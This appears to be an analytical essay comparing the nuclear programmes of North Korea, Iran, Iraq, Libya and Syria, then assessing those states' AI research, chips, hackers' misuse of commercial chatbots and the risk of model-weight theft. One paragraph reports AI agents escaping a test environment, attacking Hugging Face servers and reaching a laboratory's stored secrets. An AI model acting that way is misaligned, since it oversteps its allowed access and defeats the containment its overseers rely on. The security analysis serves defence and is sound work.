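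Muammar Gaddafi began seeking a nuclear bomb soon after he seized power in Libya in 1969, and reportedly asked China to sell him one. Libya had a Soviet research reactor by 1981 but few people able to make much use of it. Even with what it bought from the Khan network, it assembled only a cascade of nine centrifuges and never enriched any uranium. Much of the equipment was still in its crates when Libya gave up the program in December 2003. *Assessing North Korean Nuclear Intentions and Capacities* (Hymans, 2008) notes that an American commission on weapons intelligence later thought one of the likelier reasons Libya gave up was that three decades of effort had failed.

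Syria's attempt was the shortest. From about 2001 North Korea helped it build a reactor at Al Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates, that closely resembled the one at Yongbyon. Israel destroyed it on 6 September 2007, apparently not long before it was due to start. Syria cleared away the wreckage and denied that the building had been a reactor, but the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it very likely was. Nobody has publicly identified a Syrian reprocessing plant, so Syria may not yet have had a way to extract plutonium from the fuel.

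### Did foreign help decide the outcome?

Matthew Kroenig, an American political scientist, thinks foreign help matters a great deal. He listed the known cases between 1945 and 2000 in which one state gave another "sensitive" help, meaning help with a bomb design or an enrichment or reprocessing plant, or a significant amount of weapons-grade material. He argues that a proven design saves years of trial and error, and that experienced foreigners can teach skills that documents don't convey. Help can also let a state build a bomb before others have organised to stop it. For example, France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant from 1959, and Israel had a bomb by 1967.

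Kroenig then estimated how much this help raised a state's chance of acquiring the bomb in any given year. Among all states, those with help were about eight times as likely to acquire it. Among the 18 countries with weapons programmes, those with help were a little over four times as likely. The smaller figure is the better guide because it compares only states that were trying to get the bomb, but it is very uncertain. Kroenig's published margin of error implies a range from barely above one to about 17, which is unsurprising given that only three of the states that got the bomb in his period had received such help.

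Kroenig's list of states that received help poorly matches how far the five programmes got. North Korea is listed from 1997, when the Khan network began to help it, but by then it had already separated plutonium from its own reactor. Syria is recorded as receiving no help, because the data stop in 2000 and the definition of help excludes reactors. Libya received help with enrichment, reprocessing and a weapon design, and achieved the least. Domestic industry has a much larger effect than outside help in Kroenig's results. States that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity were about 30 times as likely to get the bomb as other states. But North Korea, Iran and Iraq had all probably passed that threshold by 1990, so industrial capacity does not explain why Iraq failed.

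Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, ran his own statistical tests and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. His chapter *Stop Helping Me* (2013) finds that nuclear assistance often fails to speed up a weapons programme and can impede it. Foreign parts may arrive without the practical knowledge needed to run them, and a programme that expects deliveries may neglect to train its own people. Assistance harmed Yugoslavia's programme in a different way. Many of the scientists who went abroad under civilian exchange schemes stayed there, so when Josip Broz Tito ordered a bomb after India's 1974 test, he no longer had the people to build it.

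Matthew Fuhrmann, whose research links civilian nuclear aid to the spread of weapons, doubts that many other countries resemble Yugoslavia. In a published debate (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*), he argued that Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria would all probably have done better with more training abroad. That seems right for Libya and Syria, which mainly lacked trained people. Both sides of the debate could accept that a centrifuge drawing is much more useful to a country with good engineers. Iran's history supports this. It received its first drawings in 1987, long before Libya, and still needed 20 years to install 3,000 working centrifuges.

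### Did bad management ruin the failures?

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Jacques Hymans argues that nuclear weapons projects begun after 1970 did worse than earlier ones mainly because most of them belonged to badly run governments. All seven states that began projects between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in seven years on average. Of the ten that began after 1970, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they took an average of 17 years. Hymans told Keck (2012), in *Jacques E. C. Hymans*, that it was "striking" how many states still failed to master a technology of the 1940s. He acknowledges that export controls and inspections also played a part.

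In his account, nuclear scientists and engineers work well when they have enough resources, control over their own work and a sense of national purpose. Rulers who govern through personal favours and fear, whom political scientists call neopatrimonial, tend to destroy these conditions. They promote loyal people over able ones, set impossible deadlines and change plans on a whim. Strong, rule-bound institutions restrain leaders from doing this.

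Iraq is Hymans's main example. He argues that Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, subjected the scientists to suffocating political control after taking over the nuclear programme in 1987. Gaurav Kampani replied that the trouble had begun earlier. Saddam largely left the scientists alone between 1981 and 1987, yet they made little progress. Jafar ran the project in an authoritarian way, kept his teams from talking to one another and insisted on his own choice of a key component over the proven American one. Kampani also asked why the same regime succeeded with chemical weapons and ballistic missiles. Hymans answered that Saddam "always had his fingers around his nuclear scientists' necks", and Saddam's detention of Jafar supports that. But Kampani's evidence suggests that much of the damage came from within the project, and that Iraq's industry was too weak for what Jafar was trying to do.

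In *Unclear Physics* (2016), her study of Iraq and Libya, Braut-Hegghammer argues instead that both rulers supervised their programmes too little. Each had weakened his state's institutions to protect himself from coups, and so had nobody who could check what the scientists told him. Iraqi scientists could pursue pet projects for years while reporting progress. Libya barely had a functioning civil service and had few universities that could train a nuclear workforce. Her explanation fits Libya better than Hymans's does, because meddling can only ruin a programme that has competent staff. For Iraq, both explanations are probably right about different years.

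Neither kind of mismanagement can explain the whole table, because Hymans's measure places all five states towards the neopatrimonial end. Fuhrmann counted ten neopatrimonial states that had sought nuclear weapons, of which four (China, India, Pakistan and North Korea) succeeded. Hymans disputes that India was neopatrimonial. He accepts that China's success is a puzzle and attributes it to Nie Rongzhen, the general who ran the programme and shielded his scientists from Mao Zedong's interference.

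### Why did North Korea break the pattern?

In 2008 Hymans thought, on reasonable evidence, that North Korea would probably struggle and might never field an arsenal. About 250 North Korean specialists had trained at the Soviet institute at Dubna, but only about 25 defended a thesis and only two earned doctorates. The Yongbyon complex stands on a flood plain, and river water seeped into its basements. Floods in 1995 and 1996 cut off its main power supply for months, the emergency generators failed, and equipment froze that winter. In 2006 North Korea became the first country whose first nuclear explosion yielded less than several kilotons.

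The closest parallel to North Korea that Hymans found was Romania under Nicolae Ceaușescu, another heavily industrialised communist state with an all-powerful ruling family. Ceaușescu's wife, Elena, controlled science policy and filled the institutes with people who would support her candidacy for a Nobel Prize in chemistry. Forced labourers worked on Romania's Canadian-designed power reactors, and the managers hid the lack of progress from their superiors. The bomb project had barely started when Ceaușescu was shot in 1989.

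North Korea's last test, in 2017, was at least 100 times as powerful as its first, so Hymans was wrong about what it could achieve. He was partly right about the pace. North Korea took about 26 years to get from starting work on the 5-megawatt reactor to its first explosion, compared with an average of 17 for later programmes. In a letter about Hymans's 2012 article on failing bomb projects, the German security analyst Dustin Dehez argued that a badly managed programme would eventually succeed if others left it alone, and that only outside action had stopped Iraq, Libya and Syria. Hymans replied that the policy debate was about how soon a state would get the bomb, not whether it ever could. North Korea's experience supports Dehez's warning, since its programme was slow but nobody ended it, and it eventually produced a bomb.

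The Kims may also have managed their scientists better than Hymans expected. Kim Jong Un has built blocks of flats in Pyongyang for scientists, and in 2017 state media showed him carrying one of the engine developers on his back. He kept funding missiles that repeatedly failed. Choi Hyun-kyoo, a South Korean who ran a database of North Korean research, told Reuters that he had never heard of Kim killing scientists. State media images are propaganda, and very few people from the weapons programme have ever defected, so outsiders know little about what working there is like. But a ruler who punished every failed launch would have struggled to develop so many missiles.

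A review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) concluded from Hymans's study of China that bomb projects do best when they have high priority and gifted managers, and when politicians leave the work alone. North Korea gave its project high priority, and its record since 2012 suggests that it had competent managers too. Braut-Hegghammer explains the case by treating North Korea as a strong state to which her theory does not apply. That is plausible for the army and the weapons industry, although a strong state in the ordinary sense would not have let hundreds of thousands of its people starve.

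### Old technology

R. Scott Kemp argues that a state with modest skills can build simple centrifuges, which would also explain how a poor country could succeed. The basic machine dates from the 1950s. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, helped develop it as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, then rebuilt it with a small team at the University of Virginia after his release. North Korea's method of producing plutonium also relied on 1950s engineering.

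The age of the technology explains why North Korea could succeed, but it is less useful for explaining why the others failed, since all five states had access to the same old science. Iraq even chose a 1940s method that the United States had described in the open literature. Old technology still requires people who can machine a part precisely, work out why it broke and make a better one. Iran and North Korea spent decades building those skills. Libya tried to buy finished machines instead, and Syria relied on North Korea to build its reactor.

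Any state that keeps trying becomes more likely to succeed over time, because machine tools and electronics improve and the basic physics does not get harder. This may be why Hymans's prediction looked good in 2008 and poor ten years later.

### Shelter and the danger of attack

Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) distinguishes several strategies states use to keep others from stopping their nuclear programmes. Some race openly, which usually only a great power can do safely. Others hide, but discovery tends to bring an attack or crushing pressure, and Narang counts only South Africa as having succeeded this way. Iraq after 1981, Libya and Syria all hid and failed. Iran hid until 2002 and later stayed just short of a bomb. North Korea is one of a few states that used "sheltered pursuit", in which a great power tolerates the programme and protects the state from the consequences.

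There is strong evidence that China protected North Korea. It opposed Security Council sanctions in 1993 and 1994, when outside pressure might have mattered most. After the 2006 test it voted for sanctions but, with Russia, weakened the rules on inspecting North Korean cargo. By 2014, its trade with North Korea had roughly quadrupled. China never wanted North Korea to have the bomb, but it feared the government's collapse more, because it expected a collapse to send refugees across the border and bring American troops up to it.

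China was one reason nobody attacked North Korea, and North Korea's artillery was another. About half of South Koreans live in the Seoul area, and the artillery can reach its northern edge. In 1994, when Bill Clinton was considering a strike on Yongbyon, his commanders estimated that a war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. Iraq and Iran could also retaliate with missiles, and Iraq also with chemical weapons, but neither could threaten an allied capital to the same degree.

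Protection from attack is the clearest difference in the table. Israel or the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and Libya gave up its programme nine months after the invasion of Iraq. Nobody has bombed North Korea's nuclear sites. Even with a protector, Libya would still have had its centrifuges in crates, but protection gave North Korea time that its programme could use.

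### Priority over 40 years

North Korea was interested in the bomb before it could build one. In 1962 its foreign minister, Pak Song Chol, told the Soviet ambassador that countries without nuclear weapons might be "successfully working in that direction". In the early 1970s, according to reports that Hymans considers credible, Kim Il Sung proposed in secret talks that the two Koreas develop a bomb together. Hymans uses this evidence against the common view that North Korea turned to nuclear weapons only after the end of the Cold War left it weak and isolated.

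The US State Department estimated that North Korea spent between a fifth and a quarter of its output on its armed forces in the 2010s, the highest share in the world. The estimate is rough, because outsiders have to guess both the size of the economy and the value of a conscript's labour. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put Iran's share at 2 to 3% in most of those years, though this excludes some of the IRGC's money. High spending did not guarantee success, as Iraq probably spent an even larger share during its war with Iran. The bomb itself was not necessarily expensive either. A South Korean defence institute estimated in 2022 that the North had spent only $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion on its nuclear programme over several decades, less than Iraq spent to produce a kilogram of slightly enriched uranium.

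North Korea's conduct in the 1990s shows the priority it gave its weapons programs better than its budget does. The economy collapsed after Soviet aid ended, and the famine that followed killed somewhere between several hundred thousand people and two million or more. Kim Jong Il made "military first" the official policy in the same years. The 1994 agreement had frozen plutonium production, but North Korea kept its nuclear workforce together, flew a three-stage rocket over Japan in August 1998 and bought centrifuges from Khan. Making the country poorer could not stop a government willing to continue these programs through a famine.

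Iran, by contrast, stopped or cut back its nuclear work in 1979, 2003 and 2015. In 2003 and 2015, its leaders risked losing oil exports or foreign trade, or facing public anger in elections and street protests. These decisions probably explain more of the gap between Iran and North Korea than any difference in skill, since Iran had better universities and far more money.

### What did ideology contribute?

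Hymans tried to measure North Korea's ideology using its leaders' New Year messages from 1975 to 2008. He counted references to outsiders and to communities that included North Korea, such as "the world". Of 2,182 references, 683 were to foreigners in general, 423 to South Korea and 288 to the United States. He used these counts to calculate how sharply the messages set Korea against the rest of the world and how confidently they did so. The scores were high throughout and rose under Kim Jong Il. He thinks a leader who combines fear of outsiders with great national pride will want the bomb almost regardless of cost.

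The method shows a consistent tone, but the messages are propaganda, and after 1994 they were unsigned editorials. According to Hymans, Ceaușescu had the same combination of fear and pride, but he failed to build a bomb. So this kind of ideology may explain why a state wants a bomb and keeps wanting one, but not whether it can build one.

Belief probably did help North Korea to endure, though its effect is impossible to separate from that of repression. In the late 1990s, most of a panel of American officials and outside experts doubted that the country's condition could last another five years, according to the National Security Archive. They underestimated how much hardship the government could impose. Ordinary North Koreans had no way to refuse the sacrifice, and the state fed its soldiers and weapons workers first. It also stopped its scientists from emigrating, which spared it the loss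 of expertise that crippled Yugoslavia's programme.

Self-reliance also had practical benefits for North Korea. It favoured a reactor that ran on local uranium, and it gave engineers practice in making parts that Libya would have ordered. Secrecy helped too. According to a CIA study of the early programme, Donald Gregg, a former CIA officer and ambassador to Seoul, called North Korea the "longest running intelligence failure" in the history of American espionage. He meant the failure to recruit spies there, which made it much easier to keep plants hidden.

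The same ideology also kept most scientists away from foreign colleagues who could have corrected their mistakes, and it helped keep North Korea too poor to run its factories reliably. Economic policies that the leadership defended as Korean socialism made the famine much worse. Iran's ideology was just as hostile to the United States but included a religious ruling against the bomb. This suggests that ideology can provide reasons both for and against building one, so leaders still have to decide.

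### How much can five cases prove?

Five cases are too few to show which of these causes mattered most. North Korea is the only one of the five with a bomb, so anything unique to it, from its artillery to its ruling family, could explain the outcome equally well. The causes also affect one another. China's protection made it easier to keep spending, and steady spending produced the engineers who could use Khan's machines.

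The cases of Pakistan and South Africa help a little to explain the difference. Pakistan was poor and often badly governed, but determined. It succeeded with Chinese help while the United States, which needed it during the Soviet war in Afghanistan, overlooked its nuclear programme. Its experience resembles North Korea's, though Pakistan had much more foreign technology. South Africa built six bombs by the end of the 1980s with no great power willing to shelter it. It had its own enrichment process and a stronger industrial base than North Korea, Libya or Syria, which suggests that a state with enough technical skill can build a bomb without a protector.

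## What AI do North Korea and Iran have now?

Neither North Korea nor Iran has a frontier model or is close to training one. Both have researchers who can build systems for narrow tasks, such as recognising faces, and adapt models that foreign companies publish. Both governments' hackers also use American AI services until the companies notice and close their accounts. In 2026 a South Korean security firm found signs that one North Korean group was running open-weight models on its own server.

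### North Korean research

North Korea has worked on AI since the 1990s, according to Choi Hyun-kyoo, a South Korean specialist on North Korean research. He told a forum that the country's programs for the board game Go won several international computer championships, and that the people who led that work are now in defence science (머니투데이, *세계대회 휩쓸었던 PC바둑 개발자도 있다...북한 AI 기술에 '깜짝'*, 2026).

*North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), by Hyuk Kim for 38 North, surveys the country's AI institutions. The government set up an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Kim Il Sung University opened a centre for speech and text recognition the next year, and many universities have introduced AI programmes since 2018. One company sells phones that recognise faces and voices, and another sells surveillance cameras that use neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern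 AI. Much of the research the paper covers deals with ordinary problems such as drought, air pollution and vibration in hydroelectric turbines.

Two of the projects were more sensitive. One team used machine learning to arrange the fuel in a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, the size the United States promised North Korea in 1994 but never delivered. Another, in 2022, trained a program to fight simulated battles. The program was rewarded for winning, hitting the enemy with a larger share of its shells, and surviving longer, so the researchers probably had artillery combat in mind. They cited Chinese military research on simulated air combat. Hyuk Kim considers North Korea's simulations to be at an early stage.

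*North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (38 North, 2024) used about 800 technical search terms to count North Korea's AI papers in international journals and conferences. It found 161 papers from 2017 to 2023, which put North Korea 145th out of 160 countries. China published about 860,000. The North Korean count is rough because it leaves out the country's own journals and includes papers that only used statistical methods common outside AI.

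The papers are better evidence of whom North Koreans worked with. About 70 of them had Chinese co-authors, although the UN Security Council banned most scientific cooperation with North Korea in 2016. Some of the Chinese universities are on an American trade blacklist because of their links to China's army. Hyuk Kim found no indication that the collaborations had a direct military application.

An institute at North Korea's Kim Il Sung University is also developing a chatbot, Ryongma 1.0, modelled on ChatGPT. In 2025, researchers there published a paper that claimed to train models more efficiently after analysing the structure of ChatGPT and of LLaMA, Meta's open-weight model. OpenAI has not published the design of its recent models, so the analysis of ChatGPT must rest on older papers or guesswork. Choi calls North Korea a "resource-constrained fast follower". It imports open-source models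 and adapts them for factories, farms, hospitals and the armed forces, but lacks the resources to build large models. He also warned that North Korea's performance claims need checking.

Some of these systems are used for political control. According to Choi, schools use one to analyze pupils' faces and judge their emotions and their attitude in class. A state that already watches its citizens closely doesn't need a frontier model for this kind of surveillance.

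### The chips in the papers

The best evidence on North Korea's hardware comes from the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a state research institute in Seoul. Its researchers read papers by North Korean AI scientists and noted which chips the scientists reported using. The first report, in November 2025, found that several papers listed Nvidia graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work. According to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025), the report also described research on recognising faces, tracking several moving objects at once and synthesising speech, much of it designed for weak computers and small amounts of data.

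Press accounts of that report misname one of the chips. *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* (Patrick) calls it the "GeForce RTX 2700", but Nvidia has never sold a card with that name. The correct name is almost certainly GeForce RTX 2070, a video game card that Nvidia released in 2018, which appears in accounts of the second INSS report, from June 2026.

The June report covered papers published between 2023 and 2026. *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* (羅, 2026) relates that the report found two other chips besides the RTX 2070. The Tesla P100 is an Nvidia server chip from 2016, and the Snapdragon 820 is a Qualcomm phone processor of the same age. Kim Min-jung, who wrote the report, concluded that North Korea has research servers and consumer graphics cards but not necessarily any large AI infrastructure. She thought the phone chip suggested that researchers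 are testing their programs on small devices as well as on servers.

These machines are weak by current standards. An H100, the chip that leading companies bought in large numbers in 2023, does roughly 50 times as many calculations a second as a P100 at the low precision used for AI training.

American export controls forbid sending any of these chips to North Korea. INSS thinks they arrived second-hand or through a network centred on China. Daily NK, a Seoul news outlet with sources inside the North, has reported that trading companies smuggle electronics across the Chinese border with the state's approval. But a paper that names a chip doesn't prove the chip is in North Korea, since some experiments may have run on a Chinese co-author's computer. The papers could also understate what the country has, because a weapons laboratory would not publish details of its best equipment. The Institute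 for the Study of War wrote that North Korea uses the three chips for military applications, but academic papers on faces and speech are not enough to show that.

### Drones and missiles

North Korea says it has put AI into weapons. *North Korea preps new kamikaze drones* (Nover 2025) reports that in March 2025 state media showed Kim Jong Un watching tests of suicide drones that it said used AI. The party congress of February 2026 made such drones a priority. According to Kim Sang-bae's *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, in October 2026 North Korea showed drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles that it said carried small AI models, and Kim Yo Jong boasted about AI and low-level missile flight.

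Footage of a drone hitting a target can't verify these claims, because a human pilot or a preset course could produce the same footage. Low flight is also weak evidence of AI, since American cruise missiles were following the terrain in the late 1970s without anything engineers would now call AI. The claim about drones is easier to believe, because software that recognises a vehicle in a camera image can run on a phone chip, and North Korean researchers have been publishing research on object tracking for years.

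The Institute for the Study of War judged in July 2026 that North Korea had yet to demonstrate a long-range strike drone and probably lacked the network needed to find distant targets for precision strikes. Russia may be helping, as a former head of Ukrainian intelligence claimed in 2025, and the treaty the two countries signed in 2024 includes cooperation on AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*.

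### North Korean hackers and American chatbots

Most of what outsiders know about North Korea's use of advanced AI comes from the companies that sell it. *The Offline Turn*, a newsletter report by the pseudonymous cyberwarrior76, collects their disclosures from 2024 to 2026. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that Kimsuky, a North Korean spy group, had used language models to research known software flaws, draft deceptive emails and fix scripts. OpenAI removed more North Korean accounts a year later. *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions* (The Korea Times, 2025) describes emails Kimsuky sent in 2025 with an image of a South Korean military identity card that it had probably made with AI. Google found another group using its Gemini model to study potential victims.

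In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that some of North Korea's remote IT workers, who could not write basic code or professional English, had used its model Claude to pass interviews at large American companies and then do the work. The security company Expel found a similar pattern in a group of thieves who could not program without AI and took about $12 million in three months. This kind of help may be the most useful thing AI now offers a government with thousands of moderately trained people and few excellent ones.

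North Korea's more skilled hackers also use AI. A third INSS report, published on 16 November 2026, cites Microsoft's finding that TraderTraitor, the group behind the Bybit and Binance thefts, which Microsoft calls Jade Sleet, routinely uses AI for tasks from choosing targets to writing and correcting malware, according to VOA's *북한 해킹조직, SI 활용 일상화…사이버 공격 고도화 우려*. Another group produced more than 100 decoy documents in August and September, dozens of them within a few minutes. But INSS knew of no confirmed case of AI carrying out a whole operation by itself, from breaking in to collecting the money. Google's analysts likewise said in February 2026 that they had not seen state hackers gain a breakthrough capability.

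### Models on their own server

On 9 August 2026 Genians, a South Korean security firm, reported that Kimsuky had set up language models on a server the group controlled. Genians had studied the server's logs for months and found three free programs for running open-weight models without an outside service. Someone had started one of them, because it had left a key file that it creates only when first started. Another had created a database for answering questions from a collection of documents, so the operators had apparently tried to use a model to search their files, perhaps including stolen ones. The server also held software that turns recorded speech into text.

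Genians found no large training datasets and no finished models of the group's own. It did find Korean-language beginners' guides to machine learning, and concluded that the group was still learning how to fit existing models into its tools. The same logs show an operator typing a question in Korean, translating it into English and pasting it into ChatGPT. The local models had therefore not replaced ChatGPT, perhaps because they were too weak or because the group had just begun to use them.

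The finding is credible but needs a second source, because it rests on one company, which sells protection against such attacks. News agencies could not verify it independently, according to Aaj News' *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says*. The evidence is detailed and fits what other companies have seen of Kimsuky, and North Korean spellings in the typed text also support the attribution.

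cyberwarrior76 regards the move as a response to account closures, since nobody can close a model that runs on the user's own machine or read its logs. That is a plausible motive, though Genians could not establish one. If the practice spreads, the AI companies will lose sight of some of the use they have been reporting.

The security firm DTEX reported in 2025 that North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau had opened Research Center 227, with about 90 specialists, to develop AI for hackers. This account relies mainly on DTEX and Daily NK, and nobody has publicly tied a particular attack to the centre. According to *북한 해커, AI와 결합해 더 정교해져*, DTEX investigator Michael Barnhart said that North Korean IT workers also take jobs in AI companies and bring the knowledge home.

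### Iran's plans and models

Iran began with better universities than North Korea and stated its ambitions more openly. In 2021 Ali Khamenei said the country should be among the world's top ten in AI. In August 2024, a few weeks after a national AI strategy took effect, he told the new cabinet that Iran had to master the technology's underlying layers, because foreign powers might create an AI version of the IAEA and make other countries ask permission to use AI.

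Iran usually ranks in or near the world's top 20 by number of AI papers, more than 100 places above North Korea, but its language models are built on foreign ones. PersianMind, which researchers at the University of Tehran released in 2024, is based on Meta's Llama 2. The researchers added 10,000 Persian word fragments to its vocabulary and trained it further on nearly two billion fragments of Persian text, about a thousandth of the two trillion fragments Meta had used to train Llama 2. Dorna, from the Iranian company Part, is similarly built on Llama 3. In March 2025 the government showed a prototype of a national AI platform, developed with Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, that would keep working if Iran lost its internet connection. The platform also relied on open-source models. Officials hoped to finish it by about March 2026, but by then Iran was at war.

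Hardware severely limits Iran's AI. American law bars nearly all sales of advanced chips to the country, so buyers depend on resellers abroad. Simorgh, a supercomputer that Amirkabir University in Tehran unveiled in 2021, had a stated speed of 0.56 petaflops, or 560 trillion calculations a second. On paper, 17 Nvidia H100 chips could match it. Iran may have bought better machines since, and private firms probably own some.

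Iran also loses many of its best graduates to universities and companies abroad. War gives the rest more reason to leave, and Israel's killing of nuclear scientists may discourage some from military research. It is hard to tell from outside how the fighting has affected Iranian computing. Iran had power cuts before the present war, and in June 2025 the government shut off most internet access for days, which would have cut researchers off from foreign AI services and cloud computers.

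### Iranian weapons, surveillance and hackers

Iranian commanders make claims about AI similar to North Korea's. When the armed forces received the Abu Mahdi cruise missile in 2023, officials said AI helped plan its route. Outsiders have not been able to check this, and route planning is an old technique.

The evidence on surveillance is firmer. A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2025 that Iranian authorities had installed facial recognition at an entrance to Amirkabir University to find women who broke the headscarf rules. Iran has also bought cameras from Tiandy, a Chinese company that the United States blacklisted in 2022.

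Iran has also gained indirectly from foreign AI. Leaked documents showed that the IRGC acquired a Chinese satellite in September 2024 and used it to photograph American bases in March 2026, before and after Iranian strikes. NDTV Profit's *How Nvidia Chips Ended Up Helping A Satellite Iran Used To Watch* relays a CNBC report that the manufacturer, Chang Guang, had trained a model to interpret satellite images on 16 Nvidia A800 chips. Nvidia says it sold the chips legally. The story shows that Iran can buy a finished product from a country with better chips, which may be easier than building the AI itself, but it doesn't show that Iran ran the model or that the model picked out the bases.

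Iran's hackers use American models much as North Korea's do. In August 2024 OpenAI closed accounts that an Iranian operation had used to write articles and social media comments about the American election. Very few people read them. That October OpenAI reported that a group linked to the IRGC had asked ChatGPT about industrial control equipment, but had learned nothing it could not find elsewhere. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of Gemini among the state hackers it tracked. That ranking covers only the users Google identified on its own service, so it can't show which country uses AI most.

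### Training a model and using one

Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of modern chips or more. There is no public evidence that either state has a cluster anywhere near that size, and neither could make the chips. North Korea's published work uses individual graphics cards that are eight to ten years old. Iran has more researchers who could work on a large model, but it would still need far more compute. Both states are therefore very far from training a frontier model.

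They are much closer to using one. Their operators already reach the commercial models through false accounts, though they face refusals and interruptions. They could also run open-weight models, which are less capable than the best commercial ones. An RTX 2070 has 8 gigabytes of memory, enough for a compressed model with about eight billion weights. The strongest open-weight models have hundreds of billions of weights or more and need a server with several modern chips. Either government could probably obtain a few such servers if it gave them priority. North Korea certainly has the money, and Kimsuky's operators seem to have taught themselves the basic method from public guides.

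## Could such a state steal or copy a leading AI model?

A state such as North Korea could probably steal a leading AI model if it made the theft a priority, but it would gain only a few months, because Chinese companies publish free models that catch up with the best American ones in well under a year. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, takes less skill than theft but gives a weaker copy.

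### How hard is it to steal the weights?

The standard analysis is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets. They sorted attackers into five groups and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the matching group.

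| Level | Whom it should stop | Most that one such operation would involve |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten professionals for several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists for a year, $10 million |
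| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists for years, $1 billion |

Defence becomes much more demanding with each level. A laboratory at SL2 can mostly follow good industry practice. At SL4 it needs four independent layers of protection and has to accept slower, less convenient research. At SL5 it must keep the weights on an isolated network except when they are in commercial use. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, and it still seems some way off. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the RAND study's lead researcher, proposes a national programme to achieve it, and the first draft of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in 2026.

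RAND's experts agreed about the lower security levels but not the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore based on informed opinion rather than tests.

### How well protected are the leading models?

A speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, noted that laboratories do not publicly state which security level they meet. The speaker added that some weights were still on researchers' own computers, although laboratories were increasingly keeping them inside data centres.

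The closest thing to a public claim about a laboratory's security level came from Anthropic in May 2025, when it adopted a stricter security standard for its strongest model. The standard was meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but the company's policy explicitly excluded states that target the company specifically. That is roughly SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework also uses RAND's levels, but it recommends how well developers should protect models with particular abilities and does not rate Google's own security. No leading laboratory appears to have claimed SL4 or SL5 in 2026.

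Outside checks are limited too. Laboratories hold certificates such as SOC 2, for which an auditor examines a company's security procedures, but these don't show that the company could stop a foreign intelligence service. A later RAND study examined how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce security rules, and listed verification and enforcement among the things a similar system for AI would need. Until such a system exists, outsiders mostly have to trust the companies.

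### What has leaked so far?

In the most recent known breach, in July 2026, OpenAI's own agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They ran code on 41 of its servers and also got into OpenAI's systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Such secrets are usually passwords and access keys rather than model weights. But the agents started inside the company, much as a rogue employee would, and its defences did not contain them.

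In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he worked secretly with Chinese firms. He took the files in 2022 and 2023, and Google did not notice until late 2023.

Two sets of model weights are known to have leaked, and no state stole either. In March 2023 Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 someone posted a model from the French company Mistral online, and Mistral's chief executive said that a customer's employee was responsible. In both cases the people who leaked the weights had received them legitimately, so the leaks are weak evidence of how well a laboratory would resist a determined hacker. They do show that nobody can recall a model once it is public.

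State hackers may have stolen model weights without the theft becoming public. RAND noted that most skilled intrusions go undetected for years and that governments keep many of them secret.

### Are North Korean or Iranian hackers good enough?

RAND did not place North Korea or Iran in any of its groups. North Korea's best units probably belong in the fourth group, with the leading state hackers. They reached Bybit through one of its suppliers and stayed inside a Russian missile designer's network for at least five months. In 2024 Microsoft caught one North Korean group using a previously unknown flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser, a sign of technical skill. North Korea also has IT workers who get jobs under false names, and RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant danger.

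A lack of money would not stop North Korea either. RAND cites an estimate that the country spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. That estimate is weak evidence because it comes from a defector's 2015 interview with the BBC, but the Bybit theft alone brought in roughly two to four times that amount.

North Korea may deserve a lower rating. Many of its largest thefts began with tricking one employee at a cryptocurrency firm, probably an easier target than a leading AI laboratory. Model weights are also harder to steal unnoticed than cryptocurrency, because a leading model takes up terabytes and a laboratory has a better chance of spotting the copying. On balance, a laboratory at SL3 should expect a serious North Korean effort to succeed at least some of the time, while one at SL4 would probably stop most attempts. North Korea does not seem to have the decades of accumulated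 access and secret techniques that RAND attributes to its fifth group of attackers, so a laboratory could protect itself from North Korea without reaching SL5.

Iran's hackers look weaker. American agencies have mostly described them exploiting known flaws and weak passwords, which puts them nearer RAND's third group, though some of their abilities are above it. But they have stolen from aerospace companies, and the government may have hackers that outsiders haven't identified.

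There is no public evidence that either state has tried to steal a leading model's weights. Nevo expects AI to make attackers with fewer resources stronger, so these ratings could go out of date quickly.

### Copying a model through its public service

Customers who buy access to a model can partly copy it by asking it a large number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Laboratories routinely use this method, called distillation, on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over using it on a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

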